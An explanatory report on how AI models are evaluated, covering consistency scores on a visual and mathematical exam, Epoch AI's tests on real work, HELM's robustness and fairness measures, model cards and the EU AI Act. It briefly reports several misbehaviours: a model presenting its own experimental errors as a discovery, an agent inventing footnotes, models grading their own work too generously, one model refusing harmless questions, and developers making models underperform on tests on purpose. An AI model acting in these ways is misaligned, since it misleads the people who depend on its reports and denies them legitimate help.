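Kelly and colleagues tested 18 models. The table gives the top five and four others.

| Model | One try (pass@1) | Four tries at one question, all right (pass^4) | Sixteen tries across a family, all right (family pass^4) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 97.5% | 92.4% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 97.3% | 95.8% | 86.9% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 96.8% | 95.6% | 85.8% |
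| GPT-6 Astra | 96.8% | 94.9% | 83.4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6% | 93.8% | 80.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 91.5% | 73.7% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.2% | 87.8% | 63.0% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 83.6% | 76.3% | 41.6% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 68.7% | 52.6% | 18.6% |

The top five models answer between 96% and 98% of the questions correctly on a single try, but average 85.8% on family pass^4. All five have a family pass@4 of 100%, so each can get at least one question right in every family.

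When all 18 models are ranked by the stricter family pass^4 instead of ordinary accuracy, only two pairs of neighbours swap places. Someone choosing between these models could therefore have relied on ordinary accuracy, but it would have been a poor guide to whether the top model was dependable enough for a job in which every answer has to be right.

The gaps between models depend heavily on the measure. Claude Opus 5.5 is 6.6 points behind GPT-6.2 Astra on one try and 29.4 points behind on family pass^4. Family pass^4 widens any gap in accuracy, so the larger gap doesn't by itself show that Opus is erratic as well as less accurate. If errors were equally likely on every question, a model's chance of 16 right answers in a row would be its accuracy raised to the 16th power. That is 70% for Astra and 23% for Opus, a gap of 47 points. Both models did better than this because their errors cluster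 on a small number of questions. Part of the gap comes from refusals and cut-off replies rather than wrong answers. Opus declined to answer 1.6% of the time, apparently because a safety filter misfired on harmless questions. Counting its refusals and cut-off replies as correct would raise its family score to 67.4%.

Repeating a question almost never changes whether Astra gets it right, since its pass@4 on single questions is 97.9% and its pass^4 is 97.5%. It loses most of its points on about a dozen questions, spread over about ten families, that it fails nearly every time. Across all 18 models, Kelly and colleagues attribute roughly half of the shortfall in family pass^4 to questions that a model always fails and half to questions that it sometimes fails.

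This difference matters to a firm that plans to use a model. Testing each kind of question once will reveal consistent errors, and the firm can then give the kinds that the model fails to a person. But if the model fails a question only one time in six, it will usually pass the same test, and the errors will appear after deployment.

### Where the errors fall

When a model fails in a family of four questions, it usually fails only one of them, whereas a model that lacked a skill would tend to fail several. Among the 12 best models, 61% to 85% of the families with any failure had failures on just one question. Gemini 4 Carbon has a pass^4 of 93.8% on single questions, so if its failures on the four questions were independent, its family pass^4 would be 0.938⁴ = 77.4%. The measured figure is only slightly higher, at 80.5%.

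A model's success on one version of a task is therefore weak evidence that it will succeed on another. A developer who tests only one example of each task before release will miss many of the failures. The same finding suggests that small changes in wording or layout matter more than any general inability to count or read.

Although failures within a family are nearly independent for any one model, different models often fail the same question. In one spatial reasoning family, 15 of the 18 models failed the same question, on 78 of 108 attempts, while the other three questions had 11 failed attempts in total. A company that uses a second model to check the first will catch fewer errors than it might expect, since the checker may make the same mistake. Perhaps some of these questions are harder than others in the same family. Kelly and colleagues reviewed the variants for ambiguity, but tested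 only the first question in each family on people.

About 73% of the wrong answers came from misreading a picture. The largest causes were misjudging a position, direction or path (31%) and miscounting objects (23%). The pictures in the exam are mostly clear, so this weakness is different from the one measured by tests with blurred and noisy images. Since 58% of the questions include a picture, the 73% is weaker evidence of a problem with vision than the scores for each type of question. Claude Fable 5.2 has a family pass^4 of 83.3% on mathematical and rule-following questions and 62.4% on vision, while Astra has 98.3% and 90.2%.

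The volunteers who tried the candidate questions were most accurate on vision (84%) and least accurate on mathematics and rule-following (76%), whereas the models averaged 83% on vision and 98% on mathematics. A manager who judges a model by what people find easy might therefore check its arithmetic but trust its count of the boxes in a photograph, even though the count is more likely to be wrong.

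Letting a model reason for longer before answering helps much more with mathematics than with vision. When Kelly and colleagues moved Gemini 4 Carbon from its low to its high reasoning setting, its family pass^4 rose from 55.1% to 97.5% on mathematics and from 66.8% to 69.9% on vision. The setting can matter more than the choice of model. On the low setting, GPT-6.2 Astra's overall family score drops from 92.4% to 74.3% and Claude Sonnet 5.5's from 67.6% to 35.3%, while Gemini 4 Neon's barely changes. Longer reasoning costs more, so a company that buys a model for its leaderboard score and then runs it on a cheaper setting may in effect be using a different system from the one that was tested.

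In 8% of the wrong answers, a model accepted a false premise or gave the textbook solution to a familiar puzzle even though the question differed in a key detail. This resembles the GSM-Symbolic result and shows that familiarity with a puzzle can lower a model's score.

### How far the exam describes ordinary use

These scores don't measure failure rates in everyday use, because Kelly and colleagues kept a first question only if at least one of five models available in spring 2026 got it wrong in four tries. They then put the variants through a similar filter with seven models. Suppose an old model fails 200 of 10,000 everyday questions and a new model fails 50, all among those 200. The new model's failure rate is 0.5% on the everyday questions, but 25% on a test made only of the 200 that the old model failed.

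The selection of questions may also affect the ranking. Of the seven models used in the final filter, three came from Google, three from Anthropic and one from OpenAI. If new models share their predecessors' weaknesses, the filter would have kept more questions that Google's and Anthropic's models handle badly, giving OpenAI's models an advantage. The results don't show whether this happened. OpenAI's lead could equally come from better vision, and 16 of the 18 models came out after the researchers had finished writing the questions.

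Another objection is that people would not pass such a test either. Four people tried the first question of each family, and Kelly and colleagues kept only the families whose question at least three of them solved. On the remaining 136 questions, people were right 90.8% of the time. All four were right on 86 of these questions (63%), well below the best models' pass^4. The comparison is rough, because four different people each tried once, without a calculator. But a person with 90.8% accuracy whose errors were random would get 16 in a row right only about a fifth of the time.

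Whether 16 in a row is the right standard depends on the job. For a firm that sorts invoices and corrects each mistake separately, ordinary accuracy predicts the number of corrections. If someone can easily recognise a right answer, as a programmer can by running tests on new code, pass@k is the better guide, because the model can keep trying. Requiring 16 in a row suits a chain of steps in which one error ruins the result. With 20 independent steps, a model that gets each step right 99% of the time completes the chain correctly 82% of the time, but at 97% per step this falls to 54%. Humanity's First Exam does not test such chains, and real chains would seldom consist of questions chosen because models fail them.

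With only 136 families in the sample, the margin of error on family pass^4 is four to eight points for every model in the table, so the order of second, third and fourth place could be chance.

### Can a model do Epoch AI's work?

Models that answer short questions consistently can still fail at the tasks that make up a job. Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job?* (2026) reports that in February 2026 Anson Ho, a researcher there, gave three tasks to the models of the time: rebuilding an interactive website for an economic model, writing an article about forecasts, and moving a finished article onto two websites. None of the results was good enough to use. The new website worked but gave different economic predictions from the original. Ho gave the model about forty comments on its draft article, but still preferred to rewrite it from scratch. The agent that moved the finished article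 invented the article's footnotes.

Ho attributes the contrast with benchmark scores to the need for quick, automatic grading, which restricts benchmarks to clean tasks with a definite answer. Ho thinks even OpenAI's GDPval, for which hundreds of experts built realistic office tasks, had this problem. By early 2026 models matched industry professionals on GDPval, but the effect on the economy was still small.

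Epoch repeated the exercise on a larger scale in October (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). Six models each attempted 11 tasks in five areas: graphic design, short research reports, interactive data tools, research on AI data centres, and research design. Each model received roughly the background a new employee would get, along with a workspace and a Google account. It had one attempt at each task and no human help.

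In *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026), graders judged the models' work by the standards Epoch applies to its staff, written out as a list of requirements for each task. A score is the share of requirements met, and 100% means that Epoch could safely leave the task to the model. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra tied for the highest average score, at 65%.

A model that scores 65% doesn't necessarily do 65% of the job, because the requirements it meets may be the easy ones. Epoch would have rejected or sent back all work of that standard if a person had handed it in. In one task, GPT-6 Astra ran an experiment on other models and set their output limit so low that 22% of the runs produced no answer. It then reported these failures as an important discovery about the models' abilities, and someone who read only the write-up could easily have believed it. In general, the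 models did better at coding and data analysis than at tasks that call for judgement, such as deciding what to leave out of a chart.

### A tie on the index and a gap at work

The two leading models were level in the October test. In November, after both companies had released new versions, Hong (2026) found in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none of the six models tested met the standard on any task. Claude Fable 5.2 averaged about 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%. Two Claude models analysed a data centre at the level of an outside contractor. On research tasks, the models tended to reuse existing ideas and stop at their first attempt, and they had trouble identifying the main findings.

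The two models roughly tie at the top of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one number. The index can miss such a gap partly because models with different strengths can get the same total. Lee, in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, broke down the scores of the previous versions. GPT-6 Astra led Fable 5.1 overall, by 166 to 164, but trailed it on software engineering, by 164 to 167. The overall ranking would have misled an employer whose work is mostly programming.

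Comparing the November versions on several tests makes the problem plainer.

| Test | GPT-6.2 Astra | Claude Fable 5.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch Capabilities Index | Roughly tied | Roughly tied |
| Humanity's First Exam, one try | 97.8% | 93.4% |
| Humanity's First Exam, family pass^4 | 92.4% | 73.7% |
| Epoch's own work | 65% | About 82% |

The model that was more consistent on short, easy questions did worse at long, open-ended work. Both results can be right, because the exam requires accurate vision and steady execution, while many of Epoch's tasks require judgement about what matters. A skilled researcher might likewise sometimes miscount objects in a photograph. Consistency on simple questions is therefore no substitute for testing a model on a company's own work.

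The 17-point gap comes from only 11 tasks in Epoch's October round, with one attempt at each. Suppose the gap between two models varies from task to task with a standard deviation of 25 points. The 95% margin of error on the average gap would then be 2.2 × 25 ÷ √11, or about 17 points, as large as the gap itself. The 25-point figure is a guess, and a smaller spread would make the result firmer. A single attempt also cannot distinguish a weak model from a strong one that happened to do badly, a problem that Google's six attempts were meant to solve. With so few tasks, replacing two or three could change the average noticeably.

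More tasks from Epoch would shrink that margin, but they would still come from one employer, a small research organisation that writes about AI and has its own taste in charts and prose. Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, reached a different verdict with 206 tasks from 11 fields, including law, chip design and finance. They ranked GPT-6.2 Astra first overall but judged it bad at software engineering. They chose the fields where they expect the best models to be most valuable, and deliberately left out others, such as government and real estate. A different mix of fields would change the average and could put a different model first, as could a different mix of demographic groups in a test set.

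The two tests disagree, so it is unsafe to conclude that Fable 5.2 does better work in general. Showing that models tied on a benchmark can get different results in a particular office takes less evidence, and Epoch's test, though small, is reasonable evidence of this.

Hand grading is slow, and using a model instead would be convenient. Kelly and colleagues could do this because their questions have short, definite answers. When they had Fable 5.2 review the answers marked wrong, it flagged only 3% as possibly correct. Hong's models were much less reliable at grading open-ended work, since they rated their own output above better work by people. A company that let a model grade such work might therefore get high scores for work its staff would reject.

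Benchmarks of work still have some use. In *What do "economic value" benchmarks tell us?*, Brand and Burnham (2026) reviewed three that cover digital work outside programming, and they expect models that improve on them to become more useful in practice too. They caution, however, that the tasks are well defined and largely self-contained, so even a very high score would not show that a model could do a whole job.

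Models may also improve at work in jumps that an average score hides. Meeting every requirement of a task is like getting every attempt right in Google's exam. If a task has 20 independent requirements and a model meets each one 82% of the time, it meets all 20 in about 2% of attempts. If it meets each one 99% of the time, it meets all 20 in about 82% of attempts. In one example at Epoch, Fable 5.1 could by October make an acceptable basic chart on the first try most of the time, so Hong and colleagues removed the task from the test and Epoch began to automate part of its chart-making.

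## Reporting robustness and fairness beside accuracy

Few buyers can build their own test, as Epoch did, so most rely on published scores, which usually report little besides accuracy. HELM, a benchmark from Stanford University's Center for Research on Foundation Models, was an attempt to report other properties as well. In *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models*, Liang, Bommasani and colleagues (2022) scored 30 models from 12 organisations on seven measures, using 16 core tasks such as answering questions about stories and detecting abusive comments.

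| Measure | What HELM counted |
|---|---|
| Accuracy | Right answers, or overlap with a reference answer |
| Calibration | Whether the model's probabilities match how often it is right |
| Robustness | Accuracy after harmless changes such as typos |
| Fairness | Accuracy after changes of dialect, race or gender |
| Bias | How unevenly the model's own text mentions or stereotypes groups |
| Toxicity | Share of the model's replies that an automatic detector flags |
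| Efficiency | Time and energy |

Before HELM, researchers had tested the average model on only 17.9% of these tasks, often under different conditions.

### How HELM scored robustness and fairness

To measure robustness, Liang and colleagues made altered copies of each test input that left the right answer the same, for instance by adding misspellings or changing capital letters. A model's result on an input is its lowest score on any version, including the original:

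robustness = (1 ÷ n) × sum over the n inputs of the lowest score on any version of that input

Suppose a model answers nine of ten questions correctly as written. It fails two of the nine when words are misspelled and two others when the capitals are changed. It answers 23 of the 30 versions correctly (77%), but robustness counts only the questions it gets right in all three versions. There are five of these, so its robustness is 50%. This rule resembles pass^k, with altered copies in place of repeated attempts. Adding more kinds of change can lower the score but cannot raise it, so robustness scores are comparable only if they come from the same set of changes.

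The fairness score uses the same formula but changes the inputs differently. Liang and colleagues rewrote inputs from Standard American English into African American English, or swapped words that indicate race or gender. This tests *counterfactual fairness*, meaning whether the answer stays right when only the group changes, but not whether real groups of people get similar error rates. For the few tasks whose data recorded such groups, Liang and colleagues also reported accuracy for each group.

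### Did the scores differ in practice?

More accurate models also scored higher on robustness and fairness on every task, and Liang and colleagues describe the correlations as extremely strong. OpenAI's text-davinci-002 came first on all three measures.

Part of this is arithmetic. A model can't keep a right answer it never had, so on tasks with right and wrong answers

robustness = accuracy × share of right answers that survive every change

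If accuracy ranges from 40% to 95% across models, but the share of correct answers that stay correct under perturbation ranges only from 85% to 95%, robustness scores will follow accuracy closely even if that share is unrelated to accuracy. Liang and colleagues accept that their finding depends partly on how they measured robustness and fairness.

The surviving share is more informative about robustness itself. The table gives some of HELM's less typical results, with the last column calculated from the two before it.

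| Task | Model | Change | Original score | Worst-case score | Share kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions about stories | TNLG v2 | Robustness | 72.6% | 38.9% | 54% |
| Finishing a passage | text-davinci-002 | Fairness | 81.5% | 70.3% | 86% |
| Finishing a passage | Cohere xlarge | Fairness | 81.1% | 66.0% | 81% |
| Finishing a passage | TNLG v2 | Fairness | 79.9% | 67.8% | 85% |
| Mixed classification | text-davinci-002 | Fairness | 66.7% | 40.0% | 60% |
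| Film reviews | GPT-NeoX | Robustness | 94.8% | 91.2% | 96% |

TNLG v2, from Microsoft and NVIDIA, was the third most accurate model on questions about stories but lost almost half its score when the text contained small errors. When completing passages, Cohere's model scored 1.2 points higher than TNLG v2 on the original text but 1.8 points lower on the altered text. On film reviews, GPT-NeoX lost less than four points but fell from second place to outside the top ten because the leading models' scores were so close.

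Accuracy was therefore a reasonable guide to which of two models was more robust when their accuracies differed widely. But it poorly predicted how much accuracy a particular model would lose, or how models with similar accuracy would rank in robustness.

Results for real groups differed more. On abusive comments, an Anthropic model scored 62.8% when the comment mentioned Christians and 54.7% when it mentioned Muslims, against 61.0% overall. Meta's OPT had almost the same accuracy on comments mentioning Black people (51.3%) and white people (50.8%), but small changes to the text cut these scores to 8.8% and 24.3%. Low worst-case scores are unsurprising because OPT was barely better than guessing on this task, and random guesses on four versions of a comment would all be right only 6% of the time. But guessing alone doesn't explain why the score fell so much further for comments mentioning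 Black people. Neither a robustness score for all comments nor an accuracy score for each group would have shown this difference.

Other measures sometimes moved in opposite directions. Models with higher fairness scores tended to show more gender bias in the text they generated, with an average correlation above 0.5. More accurate models were better calibrated on one set of common-sense questions but worse calibrated on another. A single word such as "fair" can therefore cover properties that conflict within the same model.

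### What the altered inputs leave out

Liang and colleagues acknowledge that automatically changing the dialect misses the other ways real people's messages differ. The swap tests on health chatbots have the same limitation.

Swapping words can also damage a question. *Dynaboard* (2021), which describes an earlier evaluation platform, replaced first names with others from lists for four racial and ethnic groups. Changing a famous person's first name may change the facts as well as the person's apparent race, so a model that then answers differently is not necessarily unfair.

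Milder changes may also make models look more robust than they are. HELM tested models on film reviews with added typos and similar errors, and on some reviews that people had rewritten so that the right answer changed. The most accurate model, GLM, lost 1.7 points on the reviews with added errors but almost nine on the rewritten ones. A model can ignore a misspelling but still rely on words that have little to do with the reviewer's opinion.

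HELM did not measure whether accuracy held up on data from a new source, because that requires knowing what data each model was trained on, which developers often kept secret. It also had no results by age, income or caste, and covered only English. A developer could therefore report all seven HELM scores without learning how a model would perform at a new hospital.

### What later versions kept

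A year later, Liang, Mai and colleagues (2023) dropped the altered inputs from *HELM Lite* because the robustness and fairness scores had correlated so closely with accuracy. They also dropped calibration because many newer models no longer provided their probabilities. They moved safety to a separate project, and Stanford CRFM's *HELM Safety* (2024) covers discrimination alongside violence and other harms.

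Dropping the altered inputs made sense for a leaderboard, whose purpose is to rank models cheaply. But the correlation came from 30 models from 2022. It later broke down, and nobody would have discovered this from a benchmark that had stopped measuring it. Leaderboard maintainers who want to save money could keep the altered inputs for a sample of questions.

HELM entered maintenance mode on June 1, 2026, according to Stanford CRFM's *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models (HELM)* page. systems-analysis.ru's *HELM Benchmark* reports that CRFM plans no new evaluations for the official leaderboards.

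### Can a few scores predict the rest?

The case for measuring less has grown stronger since 2022. Zeng and Papailiopoulos (2026), in *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval*, collected 2,604 public scores for 84 leading models on 133 benchmarks. Two underlying numbers per model explained more than 90% of the variation among models on shared benchmarks. Their program, BenchPress, uses this pattern to fill in missing scores. Given a model's results on five benchmarks, it predicted the others with a median error of 3.9 points. The predictions also preserved 92% of the pairwise rankings when true gaps of up to five points were counted as ties.

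This is useful for a developer who tests dozens of versions of a model each week. It is less useful for deployment, because half the predictions miss by more than the median error and the scores come mainly from tests of mathematics, programming, knowledge and the use of software tools. The result is therefore little guide to error rates for patients over 80 or for people who type badly. Zeng and Papailiopoulos caution that a predictable benchmark is still worth running, because the individual answers can show where a model fails and whether the test was in its training data.

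Model size may explain much of the correlation. Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, found that the dominant factor behind benchmark scores appears to be a stand-in for model size. Larger models do better at almost everything, so a sample of small and large models will show strong correlations between nearly any two tests. A buyer choosing among three large models has already removed most of the variation in size, so those correlations may be weaker among the models being compared.

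Overall accuracy and worst-group accuracy can be very strongly correlated across models even when one model does badly on its worst-served group. Imagine 30 models with overall accuracies of 40%, 42% and so on up to 98%, each scoring five points lower on its worst-served group. The correlation between the two scores is exactly 1. If the model with 90% overall accuracy instead scores 55% on its worst-served group, rather than 85%, the correlation across all 30 models is still 0.95, but a buyer of that model gets a system that is wrong for 45% of that group.

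Accuracy does set a lower limit on a group's accuracy, but only a weak one. The limit comes from supposing that every error falls on that group:

lowest possible group accuracy = 1 − (1 − overall accuracy) ÷ group's share of the cases

If a model has 95% overall accuracy, its accuracy can be as low as 90% on a group that makes up half the cases, 75% on a group that makes up a fifth, and 50% on a group that makes up a tenth. If a group makes up 5% of the cases or less, the model could get every case in that group wrong. Only testing the model on the group can rule out such a result.

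### How weighting changes the winner

Someone who measures several properties still has to choose a model, and may want to combine the scores into one. The next table shows three hypothetical models.

| | Model X | Model Y | Model Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 92 | 86 | 80 |
| Robustness | 70 | 82 | 74 |
| Worst-group accuracy | 60 | 66 | 78 |
| **Combined, weights 80/10/10** | **86.6** | 83.6 | 79.2 |
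| **Combined, equal weights** | 74.0 | **78.0** | 77.3 |
| **Combined, weights 20/20/60** | 68.4 | 73.2 | **77.6** |

With the same measurements, each model ranks first under one set of weights. The combined score also hides why a model ranks where it does. A hospital that needs at least 75% accuracy for every group should reject X and Y whatever their combined scores, and a minimum for each measure expresses that requirement better than a weight.

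Counting wins instead of averaging scores avoids adding unlike quantities, but it can make the order of two models depend on which other models are included. HELM Lite ranks models by *mean win rate*, the share of other models that a model beats, averaged over tasks. If the three measures in the table are treated as tasks, Y ranks first with 67% and Z has 50%. Suppose two weaker models are added, one scoring 79, 73 and 70 and the other 78, 72 and 69. Both are worse than Z on all three measures, but they beat Y on worst-group accuracy. Z's win rate rises to 75% while Y's stays at 67%, so Z moves into first place.

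Liang and colleagues published the full grid of HELM scores because they did not believe one formula could suit every user. They concede that so many numbers can overwhelm a reader, and that single figures such as GDP and calorie counts are useful despite their faults. A reasonable compromise is to publish an overall score with its weights and every component score.

### Model cards and what developers disclose

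A *model card* is a short document that a developer publishes with a model. Margaret Mitchell and colleagues proposed the idea in *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (2019). The card states the model's intended and unsuitable uses, what data the developer tested it on and how well it performed. It should report results separately for the groups and conditions that matter for the intended use, and for combinations of them. A card for a face classifier would report results for darker-skinned women separately, as Gender Shades did, and might also report results for poor lighting.

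Such a card lets a buyer recalculate overall accuracy for a different mix of people. It can't reveal failures in groups the developer never tested, and the format allows a developer to leave the results section nearly empty.

*Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (2026), by Anka Reuel and colleagues, compares developers' reports with evaluations by outsiders. It finds that developers' reporting on social impacts was sparse and, on bias, had declined over time, while outside researchers covered bias and differences in performance between groups more thoroughly. Outsiders can test a released model, but they usually cannot find out which groups were in its training data.

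Even ordinary benchmark scores are often missing from public reports. When Zeng and Papailiopoulos first gathered public results for 188 models and 316 benchmarks, they found scores for only 7.6% of the possible model-benchmark pairs. A score may be missing because nobody ran the test, or because a developer ran it and withheld a result they disliked.

### What the EU AI Act requires

European law will make some of this reporting compulsory for high-risk systems, which include many used in hiring, credit scoring, policing and medical devices. Article 15 of the AI Act requires these systems to achieve an appropriate level of accuracy and robustness throughout their life. Providers must state in the instructions for use how accurate the system is and how they measured this. In the Act, robustness means withstanding errors, faults and inconsistencies in the system or its surroundings, which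 is broader than coping with reworded inputs.

Article 10 requires training, validation and test sets to be relevant and sufficiently representative, and to take account of the place and setting where the provider intends people to use the system. Providers must also look for biases that could harm people's health, safety or rights or lead to discrimination, and take steps to prevent and reduce them. Article 13 requires the instructions to describe, where appropriate, the system's performance for particular groups.

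The Act sets no minimum accuracy and does not require equal error rates. A requirement for equal error rates would be hard to write because the different kinds of error rate can conflict, as they did for chest X-rays. But the Act leaves much of the meaning of "appropriate" to technical standards and to benchmarks, which Article 15 asks the European Commission to encourage. In *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?*, Eriksson, Purificato and colleagues at the Commission's own research centre urge caution about relying on benchmarks, after reviewing about 110 publications that criticise them. The problems they list include developers deliberately making a model underperform on a test, and scores on safety benchmarks often rising simply because models become more capable. A company could then present an ordinary gain in ability as progress on safety.

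These duties were due to apply from August 2026 for most high-risk systems and from August 2027 for those built into regulated products. The Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments the Commission proposed in November 2025, postpones them to December 2027 and August 2028 at the latest.

### Guiding development and certifying readiness

Koyejo argues that people in many disputes about benchmarks confuse two uses of the same score. A developer comparing this month's model with last month's needs to know only which is better, whereas a regulator deciding whether to allow a system needs a score that is meaningful on its own. Evaluators of social programmes have long called these uses *formative* and *summative* evaluation, terms Koyejo traces to Michael Scriven in 1967.

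Interviews that Koyejo cites fit this account. Practitioners in every group used benchmarks to compare models. Academics considered them suitable for tracking research, but those in product and policy often found them inadequate for real decisions. Problems arise when someone uses a score produced for one of these purposes to serve the other without new evidence.

Regulators have a harder task than companies. A company that distrusts a benchmark can run a small pilot before committing to a system, but a regulator usually has to rely on public evidence before deployment or on monitoring and recalls afterwards. Companies will also optimise their systems for whatever test the rules name. Koyejo accepts that certification works in narrow fields such as aviation and medical devices, but says that nobody yet knows how to certify most open-ended systems.

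This argument applies to robustness and fairness scores as much as to accuracy. A high fairness score on HELM is evidence that swapping a few words seldom changes a model's answers. That can guide a developer trying to reduce such changes, but it is weak evidence that the model would treat a housing agency's applicants equally.

### Measuring usefulness directly

Another response is to measure what happens to the people who use a model, instead of scoring its output. *Benchmarked Yet Not Measured* (Mondal and Bhardwaj, 2026) reviews 28 deployments in education, healthcare, software and law where good benchmark results did not lead to real benefits. It sorts the failures into three types. In *proxy displacement*, the score stands in for something it does not measure, as when the care-management algorithm predicted cost instead of illness. In *temporal collapse*, people do well while using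 the system but learn nothing that lasts. In *distributional concealment*, a good average hides a group that the system serves badly.

The 28 cases came from a search for failures, so they cannot show how often benchmark results are misleading. The middle category is still a useful addition, because none of HELM's seven measures would detect it.

Mondal and Bhardwaj define *utility* as the change in what a person can do:

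utility = capability after using the system − capability before

They calculate it separately for each kind of user, goal and setting, and the baseline can be either what users can do now without the AI or what they could do before they started using it. Suppose junior programmers fix 50% of bugs unaided. After six months with an AI assistant, they fix 70% with it but only 45% without it. The assistant adds 25 points to their current unaided rate, but that rate has fallen by five points since they started using it. A benchmark that counted only assisted fixes would report 70% and not show this fall.

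Without a comparison group, the formula can't show that the assistant caused the change. If similar programmers without the assistant rose from 50% to 60% over the same months, the assistant reduced unaided skill by 15 points rather than five. Randomised trials, like those of sepsis alarms and chatbots, provide such a group.

Such studies are slow, so Mondal and Bhardwaj also propose simulated users and quicker stand-in measures. In the chatbot study by Bean and colleagues, simulated patients did much better than real people, so a company should check its simulation against some real users before relying on it.

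### Cost and comparability

More measurement costs more money. Evaluating HELM's 30 models took $38,001 of paid access and about 19,500 hours of computing on specialised chips, and each altered version of an input adds another query per model. For a buyer, running the tests is often the smaller part of the cost. Testing three models on six versions of each of a thousand inputs produces 18,000 short answers, which software can collect and often mark automatically. Recruiting enough people from each group, recording sensitive details about them and paying experts to label their cases can cost far more, and a small firm may be unable to do it. Industry groups or public bodies could collect such test sets once and let many developers use them, keeping part of each set secret to limit contamination.

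Making the results comparable is harder. HELM gave all its models the same prompts, which made its comparisons repeatable but did not ensure they were fair, because the format of a multiple-choice question could determine which model scored higher. On one set of science questions, OPT scored 58.6% and Anthropic's model 55.8% when each model rated the options one at a time, with a correction for how likely each option was by itself. When the models saw all the options together, OPT scored 30.9% and Anthropic's model 69.6%.

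If every developer chose its own test conditions, each would pick the ones that gave its own model the best scores. Scores from tests built around one hospital or office also can't be compared with scores from another. Developers could deal with much of this by publishing two sets of results, one under shared conditions and one under the conditions they recommend to customers, along with the exact prompts and the number of people in each group. A buyer could use the shared results to make a shortlist, then test those models on its own cases with the recommended settings.
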